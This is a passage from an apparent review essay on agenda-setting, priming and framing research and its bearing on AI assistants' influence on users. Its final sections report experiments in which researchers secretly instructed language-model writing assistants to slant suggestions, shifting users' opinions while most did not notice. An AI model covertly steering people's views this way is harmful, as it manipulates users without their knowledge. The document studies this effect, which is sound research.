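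These numbers are startling next to the persuasion effects in the trials, but they measure something quite different. They compare two rankings of only five issues. The 100 voters' concerns are combined into a single list, so they don't provide 100 separate tests. Five issues can be ordered in 120 ways. One of these matches the news exactly, and four more differ only by a swap of neighbors, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Two unrelated rankings would therefore correlate at 0.9 or better about once in 24 tries. Three of the issues also got nearly equal coverage, with roughly 11 major stories each out of 558, so most of the match probably comes from foreign policy and law and order standing out on both lists, which isn't very surprising given the war in Vietnam and riots in American cities.

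A match between the news and a group of voters also needn't hold for any one voter. If the news ranks the war first and crime second, and 60 voters in a town worry only about the war and 40 only about crime, the town's combined ranking matches the news although no voter has that ranking in mind. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged the problem and said later studies should match individuals with the media they used.

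They checked one rival explanation, selective perception, within their own data. If it were right, the issues named by voters who leaned toward a candidate should have matched news about that candidate's party better than the news as a whole. Agenda-setting predicts the opposite. Among the 45 voters who leaned toward Humphrey, Nixon or Wallace, the full news was the better match in 18 of 24 comparisons. For example, the issues Democratic leaners named correlated at 0.89 with all the major items in *The New York Times* and at 0.79 with those about Democrats. The comparisons reuse the same 45 people, so this support is weaker than it looks, but it still counts against Klapper's view that audiences filter out whatever they dislike. People apparently learn from unfriendly coverage which subjects matter, even if they reject its arguments.

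### Whether the news leads

The larger difficulty is determining the direction of causation. Editors might cover what their readers already worry about, or editors and readers might both be responding to the same events.

McCombs and Shaw answered each of these objections. Studies had shown that journalists and audiences differ widely over what is newsworthy, so it would be odd if editors had matched readers' interests almost perfectly in this one case. None of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill, and five were national, so its voters could hardly have set their priorities. Voters also relied largely on the news to learn about events, since few meet a candidate or see a campaign up close, and most of what they hear from friends began as news.

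The answer about Chapel Hill is weaker than it sounds, because national outlets can follow national opinion and Chapel Hill may have shared the nation's worries. The answer about events works well for foreign policy but less well for crime or taxes, which people experience directly. It also leaves open how much influence editors have. If people learn about a war only from the news, but every competent newsroom would have covered it heavily, the coverage conveys the war's importance, but no editor decided it. For critics of AI assistants, the important question is whether a different choice of emphasis would have left people with different concerns. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations didn't prove agenda-setting.

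G. Ray Funkhouser examined whether real events could explain why news coverage and public concern matched. *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) compares news magazine coverage during the 1960s with Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem, and also with statistics on the problems themselves, such as the number of troops in Vietnam. Coverage matched public concern well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across issues, but it matched actual conditions poorly. Stories about Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or more before the events did. *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (Funkhouser, 1973) concludes that prominent issues didn't necessarily deserve the attention when they got it. It therefore seems unlikely that the press and the public were each just responding to events, though the press could still have been following the public.

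Shaw and McCombs later used timing to test that, interviewing a panel of voters in Charlotte, North Carolina, more than once during the 1972 campaign. The local newspaper's emphasis in June correlated at 0.51 with voters' concerns in October, while voters' concerns in June correlated at only 0.19 with the newspaper's emphasis in October. The newspaper therefore seems to have led voters' concerns, but it would also appear to lead if journalists and voters were responding to the same events and journalists responded faster.

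Roy Behr and Shanto Iyengar (1985) therefore examined both timing and real-world conditions, using several years of television news and polls from the 1970s. Concern about energy and inflation rose with coverage even after they allowed for actual conditions. Concern about unemployment didn't, presumably because people can see for themselves whether their neighbors have work. In West Germany, Hans-Bernd Brosius and Hans Mathias Kepplinger (1990) compared a year of television news with weekly surveys and found that coverage led concern on some issues and followed it on others. The direction of influence evidently depends on the issue. News most affects how important people consider issues they can't observe for themselves, and these are also the kind of issues they are likely to ask an assistant about.

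Reviews that pool these studies find a lower average correlation than the Chapel Hill study did. Wayne Wanta and Salma Ghanem (2007) combined 90 studies and found a mean correlation of 0.53, and Yunjuan Luo and colleagues (2019) found about 0.49 across 67. Many critics of the minimal-effects view rely on such figures, which show that the association between news coverage and public concern is common and fairly strong, but not what causes it. If coverage partly follows concern in the individual studies, averaging them does not remove that error.

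These correlations also aren't directly comparable with the effects measured in persuasion trials. The usual formula converts a correlation of 0.5 into a Cohen's d of about 1.15, which would be an enormous effect on a person. But many of the correlations compare lists of issues, and averaging out individual differences tends to raise such figures. To answer the causal question, researchers had to control what news people saw, which they did in the 1980s in experiments with altered broadcasts.

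### From issues to their attributes

Agenda-setting researchers had meanwhile extended the idea from the salience of issues to the salience of their attributes, meaning the features that people associate with an issue or a candidate. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe this extension, called *second-level agenda-setting*, in *Agenda-Setting Research*. Besides studying whether residents consider housing one of their town's most pressing problems, for example, researchers can study what comes to mind when residents think about housing, such as traffic, rents or the look of the high street.

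The method is much the same as at Chapel Hill. Coders count how often the news mentions each attribute, interviewers ask people an open question, and the researchers compare the two lists. In a study of Spain's 1996 election, McCombs and several Spanish colleagues asked voters in Pamplona how they would describe each party leader to a friend who knew nothing about the person. The voters' descriptions resembled those in the local and national media. The old objection applies here too, since reporters and voters can independently notice that a leader is dull.

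Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that this moves agenda-setting closer to framing, and it overlaps considerably with emphasis framing. The change also blurs Cohen's distinction. Someone who thinks of the new flats mainly as a source of traffic has only been told what to think about, but will probably like the flats less than someone who thinks of them as homes for young families. Researchers often also code whether each attribute is favorable or unfavorable, which comes very close to measuring opinion.

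This version suits assistants better than the original does. Broadcasters choose the subjects of the evening news, so they can introduce new issues to viewers, whereas a person who opens an assistant has usually picked the subject already. The resident came to write about the flats, and the assistant is unlikely to raise defense spending, but it has to decide which features of the flats to mention and in what order.

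### Audiences that choose their news

By the 2000s it was no longer obvious that people saw the same news. In *A New Era of Minimal Effects?*, Bennett and Iyengar (2008) argued that the society described by the field's founders had disappeared. When a few television networks dominated, people of all political views watched much the same bulletin, including many with little interest in politics. Cable and the internet let partisans choose outlets that agreed with them and let everyone else avoid the news. Bennett and Iyengar expected news to mostly reinforce the opinions of such audiences, so minimal effects would return. Lazarsfeld had found in 1940 that family and friends largely kept voters from changing their minds, and now people's choice of channel would have the same effect. Iyengar had helped produce some of the best evidence for agenda-setting, which made the argument harder to dismiss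 as hostility to the field.

R. Lance Holbert, R. Kelly Garrett and Laurel Gleason replied in 2010. They objected, as Klapper had, to treating reinforcement as no effect, since a voter who becomes more certain is more likely to act. They also disputed how selective people are, citing evidence suggesting that people like to find agreement but don't go out of their way to avoid the other side. They argued that greater choice might make some messages more powerful, because people pay closer attention to what they have chosen to look for.

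Bennett and Iyengar replied in *The Shifting Foundations of Political Communication* that their critics had missed the problem of *endogeneity*. If conservatives choose a conservative channel, its viewers will hold conservative views whether or not the channel has changed anyone. The more freely people choose, the less researchers can learn about influence from surveying viewers. This is a strong objection to the surveys but a weaker argument that effects are small, because a method that can't separate choice from influence can't rule out influence either. Holbert and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about reinforcement, but Bennett and Iyengar are right that the old surveys could no longer settle much.

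How far their prediction applies to AI assistants depends on why people choose an assistant. Someone who picks one because it writes good letters hasn't screened it for political agreement, and the audits that found similar leans across companies suggest that switching to another would often change little. In this respect, assistant users resemble the old network audience more than the partisans of cable news. That could change if assistants adapt to their users' politics. People would then get material they agree with without looking for it, and the most likely effect would again be to reinforce their existing views.

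## Experiments on news: agenda-setting, priming and framing

Shanto Iyengar and two colleagues dealt with the problem of causation by editing the television news. In November 1980 they paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to come to Yale University on six consecutive days. They told participants the study was about how the public evaluates news programs. On the first day, participants filled in a long questionnaire that asked, among other things, how important they considered eight national problems. On the next four days they watched what they believed was the previous evening's network news. On the last day, 24 hours after the final broadcast, they answered the questions about importance again.

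In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) altered the broadcasts, usually by replacing a story from the middle of the program with one that a network had aired earlier. One group saw 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defense, spread over the four days, while a control group saw nothing about defense. The researchers asked participants not to watch the network news at home that week because they might have spotted the edits. In discussions afterwards, no participant doubted the cover story.

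Before the broadcasts, the first group ranked defense sixth among the eight problems. Afterwards they ranked it second, behind inflation, while its rank in the control group stayed about the same. In a second experiment in February 1981, each of three groups watched extra stories about one problem (defense, pollution or inflation) and none about the other two. Defense rose from sixth to fourth among those who saw the defense stories, and pollution rose from fifth to second among those who saw the pollution stories. Inflation didn't become more important to those who saw the inflation stories, probably because their average importance score for it was already 18.5 out of 20.

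Rankings make these changes look rather dramatic. The underlying measure combined four questions into a score from 4 to 20. In the first experiment, the defense group finished about 1.7 points above the control group after adjustment for people's first answers, or roughly a tenth of the scale. The differences in the second experiment's two successful comparisons were about 7% and 13% of the scale. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots instructed to persuade moved policy opinions by 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. The scales measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that perceived importance is far easier to move than opinion.

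The groups were also small, with 13 to 15 people in each. The researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, who sometimes chatted as they watched. If one viewer got a session worrying about the Soviet army, several answers would shift together, and a statistical test that treated them as independent would overstate the certainty of the result. More data later reduced this worry. Iyengar and Kinder's *News That Matters* (1987) covers 14 experiments with more than 1,000 participants, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Which comes first, TV news or public views?*. The main result, that issues with extended coverage became more important to viewers, held up.

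It is less clear that attention alone produced the effect. The inserted stories described a military with poorly educated recruits and too few tanks to stop a Soviet advance in the Persian Gulf. A viewer who learns this has a reason to worry more about defense. But Iyengar and colleagues found that people who remembered more from the stories didn't change more. The people who changed least were those who argued with the stories, for instance by writing that a report was one-sided. Viewers who knew more about politics argued most. This slightly supports the critics' guess that people resist an assistant's slant less, since the order of the paragraphs in a letter gives them little to argue with.

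### Priming, or people learning their party's position

The same experiments tested priming. Participants rated how well President Jimmy Carter had handled each problem and how well he had done overall. If defense stories make people judge a president more by defense, his defense and overall ratings should correlate more strongly among people who saw those stories. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.59 for viewers of the defense stories and 0.38 for the control group. In the second, it was 0.88 for the defense group and 0.53 for everyone else. The gaps for pollution and inflation were smaller but in the same direction. Inflation coverage seems to have changed how people judged Carter even though it hadn't made them think inflation was more important.

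With groups this small, the gap between 0.59 and 0.38 could easily be chance, although the gap between 0.88 and 0.53 is harder to dismiss. When participants in the first experiment judged Carter's competence instead of his overall performance, the result was the reverse of what priming predicts. Iyengar and colleagues called the evidence for priming "considerable, if imperfect", which seems fair.

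Even with larger samples, the correlation between viewers' opinions of Carter's defense record and their overall opinions of him could rise without priming. Suppose a viewer who likes Carter has never thought about his defense record. After four days of stories about the military, the viewer has to form an opinion of that record, and may decide it was good because Carter is good. A viewer who dislikes Carter may decide the opposite. The correlation rises as priming predicts, yet neither viewer has changed the standards they use to judge presidents.

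The political scientist Gabriel Lenz made a related objection to research on campaigns in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (2009). The paper reanalyzed four apparent cases of priming with panel data from before and after an issue became prominent. In one, the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. As the candidates argued about the plan, voters' opinions of it came to match their choice of candidate more closely.

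Suppose half of each candidate's supporters favor such a plan in the summer, and by November 70% of Bush's supporters and 30% of Gore's do. Unlike a single survey in November, a panel can help distinguish voters who switched candidates because the plan now mattered more to them, which would be priming, from voters who kept their candidate and changed their view of the plan. Lenz found little evidence of priming and a good deal of evidence for the second process, in which coverage taught people where the parties or candidates stood and many then adopted the position of the side they already preferred.

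This counts against the theory of priming, but it doesn't make the media harmless. On Lenz's account, attention to an issue still changes what people think about it, but their party determines the direction of the change. A news organization that stressed an issue to move everyone the same way would therefore probably fail. A resident writing about 120 new flats may have no party position to learn, in which case Lenz's process wouldn't apply.

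Lenz's evidence also concerns opinions about policies, while Iyengar and colleagues asked about a president's performance, so it doesn't directly overturn their results. In *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014), the political scientist Michael Tesler suggested a way to reconcile the two. He argued that new information often primes firmly settled attitudes, but that when people's views on a subject are loose, extra attention leads them to change those views instead. That seems to me a plausible reading of both literatures, but it means that a critic who warns of priming has to explain which settled attitude an assistant would activate.

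### Timing the news at random

The research above asked people questions, whereas King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, counted what Americans posted publicly on Twitter. After years of negotiation, they persuaded 33 news outlets, mostly small, to let them choose when to publish certain stories. For each experiment, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed on a subject within it and prepared articles. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run. They ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016.

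Each pair of weeks counts as one comparison, no matter how many people use Twitter. The researchers accepted this because readers talk to one another, which would have exposed any untreated group of Americans to the articles' effects.

About three extra articles led to 13,166 extra posts about the broad policy area over the following six days. King and colleagues describe this as a 62.7% increase, but that compares a week of extra posts with one day's normal volume. Compared with the whole week's normal volume, the increase is 10.4%. That is still a lot for three articles in outlets the size of *The Progressive*, although a new episode of the television drama *Scandal* set off about a hundred times as much Twitter activity. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Because the researchers kept adding experiments until the results reached statistical significance, the estimate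 is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anything from nearly zero to twice as large.

Among posts that took a side, the articles also shifted the balance of opinion 2.3 percentage points toward the view in the articles. King and colleagues hadn't designed the study to measure this precisely, and the shift was statistically significant only when they combined five or six days of posts. They also stress that it needn't mean anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed may have been more likely to join in. By a rough calculation, if posts normally split evenly and the shift held all week, about three quarters of the extra posts would have had to agree with the articles for this alone to explain it. That is plausible, since the outlets included *The Nation*, *Ms. Magazine* and Truthout, which are all on the left.

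The effects on volume and direction can't be compared by size, even though the first figure is more than four times the second, because one is a percentage increase in posts and the other is a change in a share. But the experiment gives the critics a much-needed example of a media source changing what people did in public without clear evidence that it changed their opinions. A persuasion trial would have missed most of this effect. If an assistant led many residents to complain to the council about traffic, councillors might respond to the number of complaints whether or not the residents' views of the flats had changed.

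### Stories a channel leaves out

News organizations also influence people through what they don't report, and viewers can't easily notice a missing story. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla offered 304 regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and made no offer to another 459. *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), from the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the participants had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week and that 92% called themselves Republicans. The paid group watched CNN for an average of 5.8 hours a week, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*.

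The experiment appeared in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. People who switched to CNN for a month learned different facts about current events and the candidates' positions. They also liked Donald Trump less and supported voting by mail more. But CJR notes that they remained Republicans and didn't change their attitudes on race, climate change and policing.

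Broockman and Kalla's explanation includes agenda-setting and framing, but they particularly emphasize what they call *partisan coverage filtering*. Picot's interview with the two researchers, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes this as reporting information selectively, according to whether it helps the network's side. A viewer can learn only true things from a channel and still end up with a badly skewed picture, because the channel never reports the facts that hurt one party. People who had switched to CNN noticed the gap once they had another source to compare with, and became less likely to agree that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad. Broockman and Kalla believe that CNN filters its coverage too, and they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been president.

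The experiment can't show how much of the change came from omission. CNN and Fox differ in story selection, presentation, guests and tone, and participants got all of these differences at once. The treatment was also much longer than in the usual persuasion trial, at more than 20 hours over the month. Most of the effects faded after the payments stopped and participants went back to their old viewing habits. This resembles the decay in the chatbot trials, except that here participants had returned to a source that pushed the other way.

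*Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) separated effects on factual beliefs from effects on opinions more cleanly than earlier work. Working with Focus Online, a large German news site, the researchers showed volunteers a copy of its front page with either a true or a false story. In one experiment, the true story reported that crime had fallen for the fifth year in a row, and the false one reported that it had risen. Afterwards, 68.5% of people who saw the true story knew that crime had fallen, against 35.2% of those who saw the false one. But the two groups felt about equally safe walking alone after dark and had similar views on facial recognition in public places. Results were similar for stories about unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap, each tested with more than 3,000 participants.

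This supports the skeptics in one respect, since a 33-point difference in what people believed had no detectable effect on what they wanted the government to do. However, participants saw a single page, for as long as it took to scroll or click, and answered questions immediately afterward. The policy questions were also only loosely related to the facts. Someone who learns that crime has fallen has no obvious reason to change their mind about facial recognition. The Fox viewers had a month of connected stories about people and parties they were about to vote on, which may be why some of their attitudes also changed.

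### Two experiments on framing

The best-known framing experiment has nothing to do with the news. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two psychologists, described it in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read these options:

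- Program A will save 200 people.
- Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Another group read the same options in terms of deaths:

- Under program C, 400 people will die.
- Program D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will die.

A and C are the same program, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, and B and D are also the same. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second. People preferred a sure thing when they were thinking about lives saved and a gamble when they were thinking about lives lost, although every program had an average outcome of 200 survivors.

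The 50-point swing is much larger than any effect in the persuasion trials, and writers often cite it to show that framing is powerful. However, the disease was imaginary, participants had no earlier opinion about the programs, and nobody was there to point out the other wording. The psychologist David Mandel has also argued that many readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the options aren't quite equivalent, and people are less irrational than they look.

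Most political framing is emphasis framing. Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley studied it in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997). They showed participants one of two local television stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, an American white supremacist group. One story presented the rally as a free-speech issue and the other as a threat to public order. Viewers of the free-speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment using a simulated electronic news service had the same result.

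Nelson and colleagues also looked at why the framing had an effect. They found that the stories changed how important public order seemed to people when they thought about the rally. They found no sign that the public-order story worked through *accessibility*, meaning that it made ideas about disorder come to mind more easily. Researchers often use "salience" to cover both importance and accessibility, but the difference matters because people may have little chance to resist a frame that works by bringing an idea to mind, while they can think over and reject a judgment that public order matters in this case.

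Druckman (2001) gives both the Klan rally and the disease problem as examples of framing effects, and notes that some scholars take such effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent. The disease problem gives some support to that charge, since the facts are the same and only the words differ. The rally gives much less, because someone who becomes more tolerant after a reminder about free speech hasn't made a mistake.

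### Changing the weights

Researchers often describe emphasis framing with a simple model in which an attitude is a weighted sum of considerations:

attitude = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

Each e is the person's evaluation of the matter on one consideration, and each w is the weight the person gives that consideration. The weights add up to 1.

Take the resident and the new flats again. The resident thinks the flats would be very good for young families, which we can score as +4, and fairly bad for traffic, which scores −3. Two drafts of the letter stress different considerations and leave both evaluations alone:

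| Consideration | Evaluation | Weight after a draft about families | Weight after a draft about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes for young families | +4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Traffic | −3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| **Attitude to the flats** | | **+1.2** | **−0.9** |

The draft about families leaves the resident in favor (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.2), while the draft about traffic leaves the resident opposed (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.9). The resident's beliefs about families and traffic are the same in both cases.

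With two considerations, the change in attitude equals the change in weight multiplied by the gap between the evaluations, which here is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Emphasis can therefore reverse someone's verdict only if they have mixed feelings. If the resident thought the flats would be good for families (+4) and slightly good for traffic too (+1), the attitude would stay between +1 and +4, still in favour, whatever the weights. This may partly explain why campaigns have so little effect on votes for president, since few strong partisans have mixed feelings about the other party's candidate.

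The same arithmetic describes priming if the mayor replaces the flats and the considerations are the roads and schools. In these terms, Lenz's objection is that researchers had mistaken a change in evaluations for a change in weights.

The model also shows how emphasis could change many people's opinions while an experiment finds no average effect. Suppose a draft stresses that the flats will bring newcomers to the town. Half of residents like the idea (+3), half dislike it (−3), and everyone is neutral (0) about everything else. If the draft raises the weight on newcomers by 0.2, half the residents become more favorable by 0.6 and half become less favorable by 0.6, so the average stays the same. Researchers can detect this by checking whether opinions have spread out, or by looking separately at people who started with different views. People who run trials of unsteered assistants should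 look for this, as Coppock and colleagues did with advertisements.

However, the model is mainly a way to keep track of evaluations and weights. Nobody can observe the weights directly, and a real draft about traffic would probably tell the resident something new, such as the number of cars at rush hour. That would change the evaluation as well as the weight, and an experiment that measures only the final attitude can't separate the two effects.

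### Limits on framing

A frame's effect depends partly on who is speaking. Druckman tested this in another 2001 paper, *On the Limits of Framing Effects*. In one experiment, people read an argument about government help for the poor that came either from Colin Powell, a widely respected general, or from Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy talk show. The argument moved opinion only when it came from Powell. This suggests that people treat frames as a kind of advice and ignore it when they don't trust the source.

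Later studies suggest that credibility offers weaker protection. In *When do sources persuade*, researchers invented a news outlet and made some people trust it more, which made its arguments somewhat more persuasive on partisan topics but not on a less political one. *Influence of unknown media on public opinion* found that people avoid unfamiliar outlets, but that these outlets influence their readers' opinions about as much as established ones do. Anand and colleagues also put their true and false crime stories in an advertisement from an outlet they had made up, TruthExpress.de. The difference in knowledge was still 23.7 points, compared with 33.3 when the stories appeared as the site's own news.

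Distrust therefore seems to protect people mostly by keeping them away from a source. It offers little protection against an assistant, because a resident who has asked for a letter will read the draft even if they say they distrust AI.

Opposing frames can also cancel each other out. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and Druckman gave people different combinations of arguments about a proposal to limit urban growth and about a rally by a hate group. A strong argument moved opinion when people saw it alone, but when they saw strong arguments on both sides, the effects largely offset each other. Repeating a weak argument didn't help it much against a strong one. Experiments that show each person a single frame, as Nelson and colleagues did with the Klan rally, therefore probably exaggerate the effect of framing in a public debate where people hear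 competing frames. They may be more accurate for a private conversation with an assistant, at least until the person hears the opposing argument from someone else.

Many framing effects also fade within days or weeks, but most experiments give people a frame and then nothing more until the follow-up survey. When Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) let participants choose what else to read, participants kept the view they had formed from the first frame. They held it about as firmly as if they had seen that frame several times, apparently because they looked for information that fitted it. A frame that fades in an experiment where people have nothing to look up may therefore last when they can seek out more information. Someone who asks an assistant a question and then several follow-ups is in a somewhat similar position, since the first answer may shape what they ask next.

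The last difficulty is that researchers disagree about what "framing" should cover. In *The End of Framing as We Know It* (2016), Michael Cacciatore, Dietram Scheufele and Iyengar complained that researchers use the term for almost any effect of how a message is put together. They wanted to reserve it for equivalence framing, because they thought emphasis framing was too hard to distinguish from agenda-setting, priming and ordinary persuasion. A later review, *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (2022), is more accepting of the variety but also describes the literature as fragmented.

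Their complaint matters because a critic who says that framing effects are large may be thinking of the 50-point swing in the disease problem, when the assistant in question is stressing traffic over housing. These are different processes, and we can learn very little about the size of one by measuring the other.

### Small persuasion effects

A source with small persuasion effects may still have a large influence in other ways. The articles in King and colleagues' experiment caused thousands of people to write about an issue, and the Fox viewers learned facts about the election that their usual channel had left out. A trial that measures only support for a policy would miss much of this.

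Framing changes opinions, which persuasion trials measure, so critics can't use framing research to dismiss those trials. In Nelson and colleagues' experiments, framing changed how tolerant people were of the Klan, and an ordinary survey question was enough to detect the change. If unsteered assistants framed policies strongly enough to move most users the same way, Aldahoul and colleagues should have detected it in their three-minute chats, but they estimated an effect close to zero. Small effects or effects in opposite directions are still possible, but a large, overlooked framing effect is unlikely.

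Earlier exposure could also hide an influence from these trials. If people have already heard a frame many times, hearing it once more in an experiment may do nothing, even if the earlier exposure changed their views a good deal. This was already a problem for experiments on news, since participants had usually been following the same issues at home, and it will be worse for assistants. Someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may have absorbed its usual emphasis before joining a study, so three more minutes would have no effect. The result would look the same if the assistant had never influenced them. To tell these cases apart, researchers need people who haven't used an assistant much, or a new default that users haven't encountered.

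## Experiments with biased writing assistants

Jakesch and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether a slanted writing assistant changes its users' opinions. They used GPT-3, a language model older than ChatGPT, so few participants could have had much practice with assistants. Earlier experiments had looked mostly at the text people produced. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes some in which people wrote more favorable reviews when the predictive text leaned positive. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to know whether the same effect occurs when people write about a public issue, and whether people still hold the suggested opinion after they stop writing.

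The researchers recruited 1,506 Americans online and showed them a mock Reddit-style discussion page that asked whether social media is good for society. They chose this question because it is politically relevant but most people don't hold firm views on it. Each participant had to write a reply of at least five sentences. A control group of 507 people wrote without help, 508 had an assistant that favored social media, and 491 had one that criticized it. When a writer with an assistant paused for about a second and a half, a suggestion appeared in grey text, letter by letter. The writer could accept it one word at a time, ask for a different suggestion or keep typing.

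To create the slant, the researchers put a hidden instruction before the participant's text, telling GPT-3 to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This was not enough when participants argued firmly for the other side, because GPT-3 continued their argument. The researchers therefore inserted another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Human raters judged that, with both instructions, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested took the intended side and 8% were balanced. When GPT-3 was finishing a sentence the participant had begun, only 62% of its suggestions took the intended side.

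GPT-3 tends to follow the writer, so without the second instruction the assistant would often have helped people say what they were already saying. The experiment shows what can happen when someone works to keep the assistant from doing this.

### What people wrote and what they thought afterwards

Another 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the replies. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good. People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Averaged over whole replies, each assistant shifted the opinion expressed by about d = 0.5.

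Part of this shift is trivial, because the assistant wrote some of the text. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves, wrote 25% jointly with the assistant and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four participants accepted nothing, while one in ten took more than three quarters of their reply from the assistant. By a rough calculation, the accepted text would explain about three quarters of the shift if it leaned as the raters' figures suggest and replaced average sentences from the control group. That is probably too high, since people mostly accept suggestions they agree with and might have written something similar anyway. So the sentences people wrote themselves seem to have shifted as well.

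The effect was also larger among people who wrote quickly. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the replies of people who took less than 160 seconds by 0.38 points. The replies of those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20 points (d = 0.34), even though they had plenty of time to write five sentences of their own.

Participants then answered a survey about social media. Of those who had used the favorable assistant, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Across the full range of answers, the difference was d = 0.22, and the critical assistant shifted opinions by d = 0.19 in the opposite direction. The effect on opinions was less than half the effect on the text, which makes sense, because people can leave a sentence in their text without quite believing it.

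Most people didn't notice the assistant's slant. Only 10% of those whose view it supported did, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. Even among people whose view it opposed, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. About a third of those whose view it supported thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those whose view it opposed.

### Testing more divisive subjects

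Four of that study's five researchers also worked on *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026). The paper reports two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting data.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about the use of standardized tests in education. One group had a GPT-3.5-based assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favor of the tests. A second group wrote unaided. A third saw the assistant's arguments as a list beforehand, then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about their opinion of standardized tests, mixed with questions on unrelated subjects to help hide the study's purpose.

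Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on standardized tests than the control group, on a five-point scale. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, an openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income also moved people by about half a point on a five-point scale, which in that study was d = 0.36. If opinions about standardized tests are about as spread out as opinions about basic income, the writing assistant had an effect of roughly the same size.

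The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant. This is the most useful comparison in the study because both groups saw the same arguments for standardized tests, but only the assistant group saw them in the middle of writing a sentence.

The other experiment asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote anything. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking (a method of extracting oil and gas). The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant added that America should outlaw the death penalty as a cruel and unusual punishment. People who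 received slanted suggestions shifted their opinions toward the assistant's side, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

This answers one doubt about the GPT-3 study, which used a deliberately mild topic, because many people have firm views on the death penalty. As in that study, most participants did not notice the bias or its influence. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most disagreed that it had influenced them.

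### How a suggestion might change an opinion

The resident writing to the council about the new flats might accept a suggestion that the flats will "bring life back to the high street", and later feel more favorable toward them. Jakesch and colleagues consider three explanations for this kind of change. The suggestion may have told the resident something new. The resident may have felt some social pressure to agree with the assistant, as people do with a human partner. Or the resident may have inferred their own opinion from the letter, thinking something like "I wrote that the flats would be good for the high street, so I suppose I'm in favor".

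New information probably explains some of the effect. In the interviews described below, one participant said that "misinformation" and "hate speech" wouldn't have come to mind without the suggestions. But if information were the whole explanation, a list of the same arguments should have worked as well as the assistant. Jakesch and colleagues also point out that their participants' text leaned toward the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas people persuaded by good arguments should shift gradually. This second point is weaker than the first because the sentences include text the assistant supplied, so we can't tell from them when anyone's opinion changed.

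The comparison with the list has a weakness too. People read the list once, before writing, and may have skimmed it or forgotten part of it. The assistant's suggestions kept appearing, one at a time, as the writer was looking for something to say. The suggestions may have worked better just because people paid more attention to them.

There is little evidence that the GPT-3 assistant influenced participants through social pressure. Most participants credited it with expertise, but people can believe an expert without feeling obliged to agree. The researchers had presented the assistant as a tool without a name or personality, and participants gave no sign in their comments that they felt such an obligation.

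The idea that people infer their opinions from what they have written is called *self-perception theory*. It fits the finding that people who accepted more suggestions shifted their opinions more, although people also accept more suggestions when they already agree with them. Williams-Ceci mentions two related possibilities in Dolan's article. One is *cognitive dissonance*, in which people adjust the attitude they report to match what they have just written. The other is *biased scanning*, in which writing about one side of an issue makes that side's arguments come to mind most easily.

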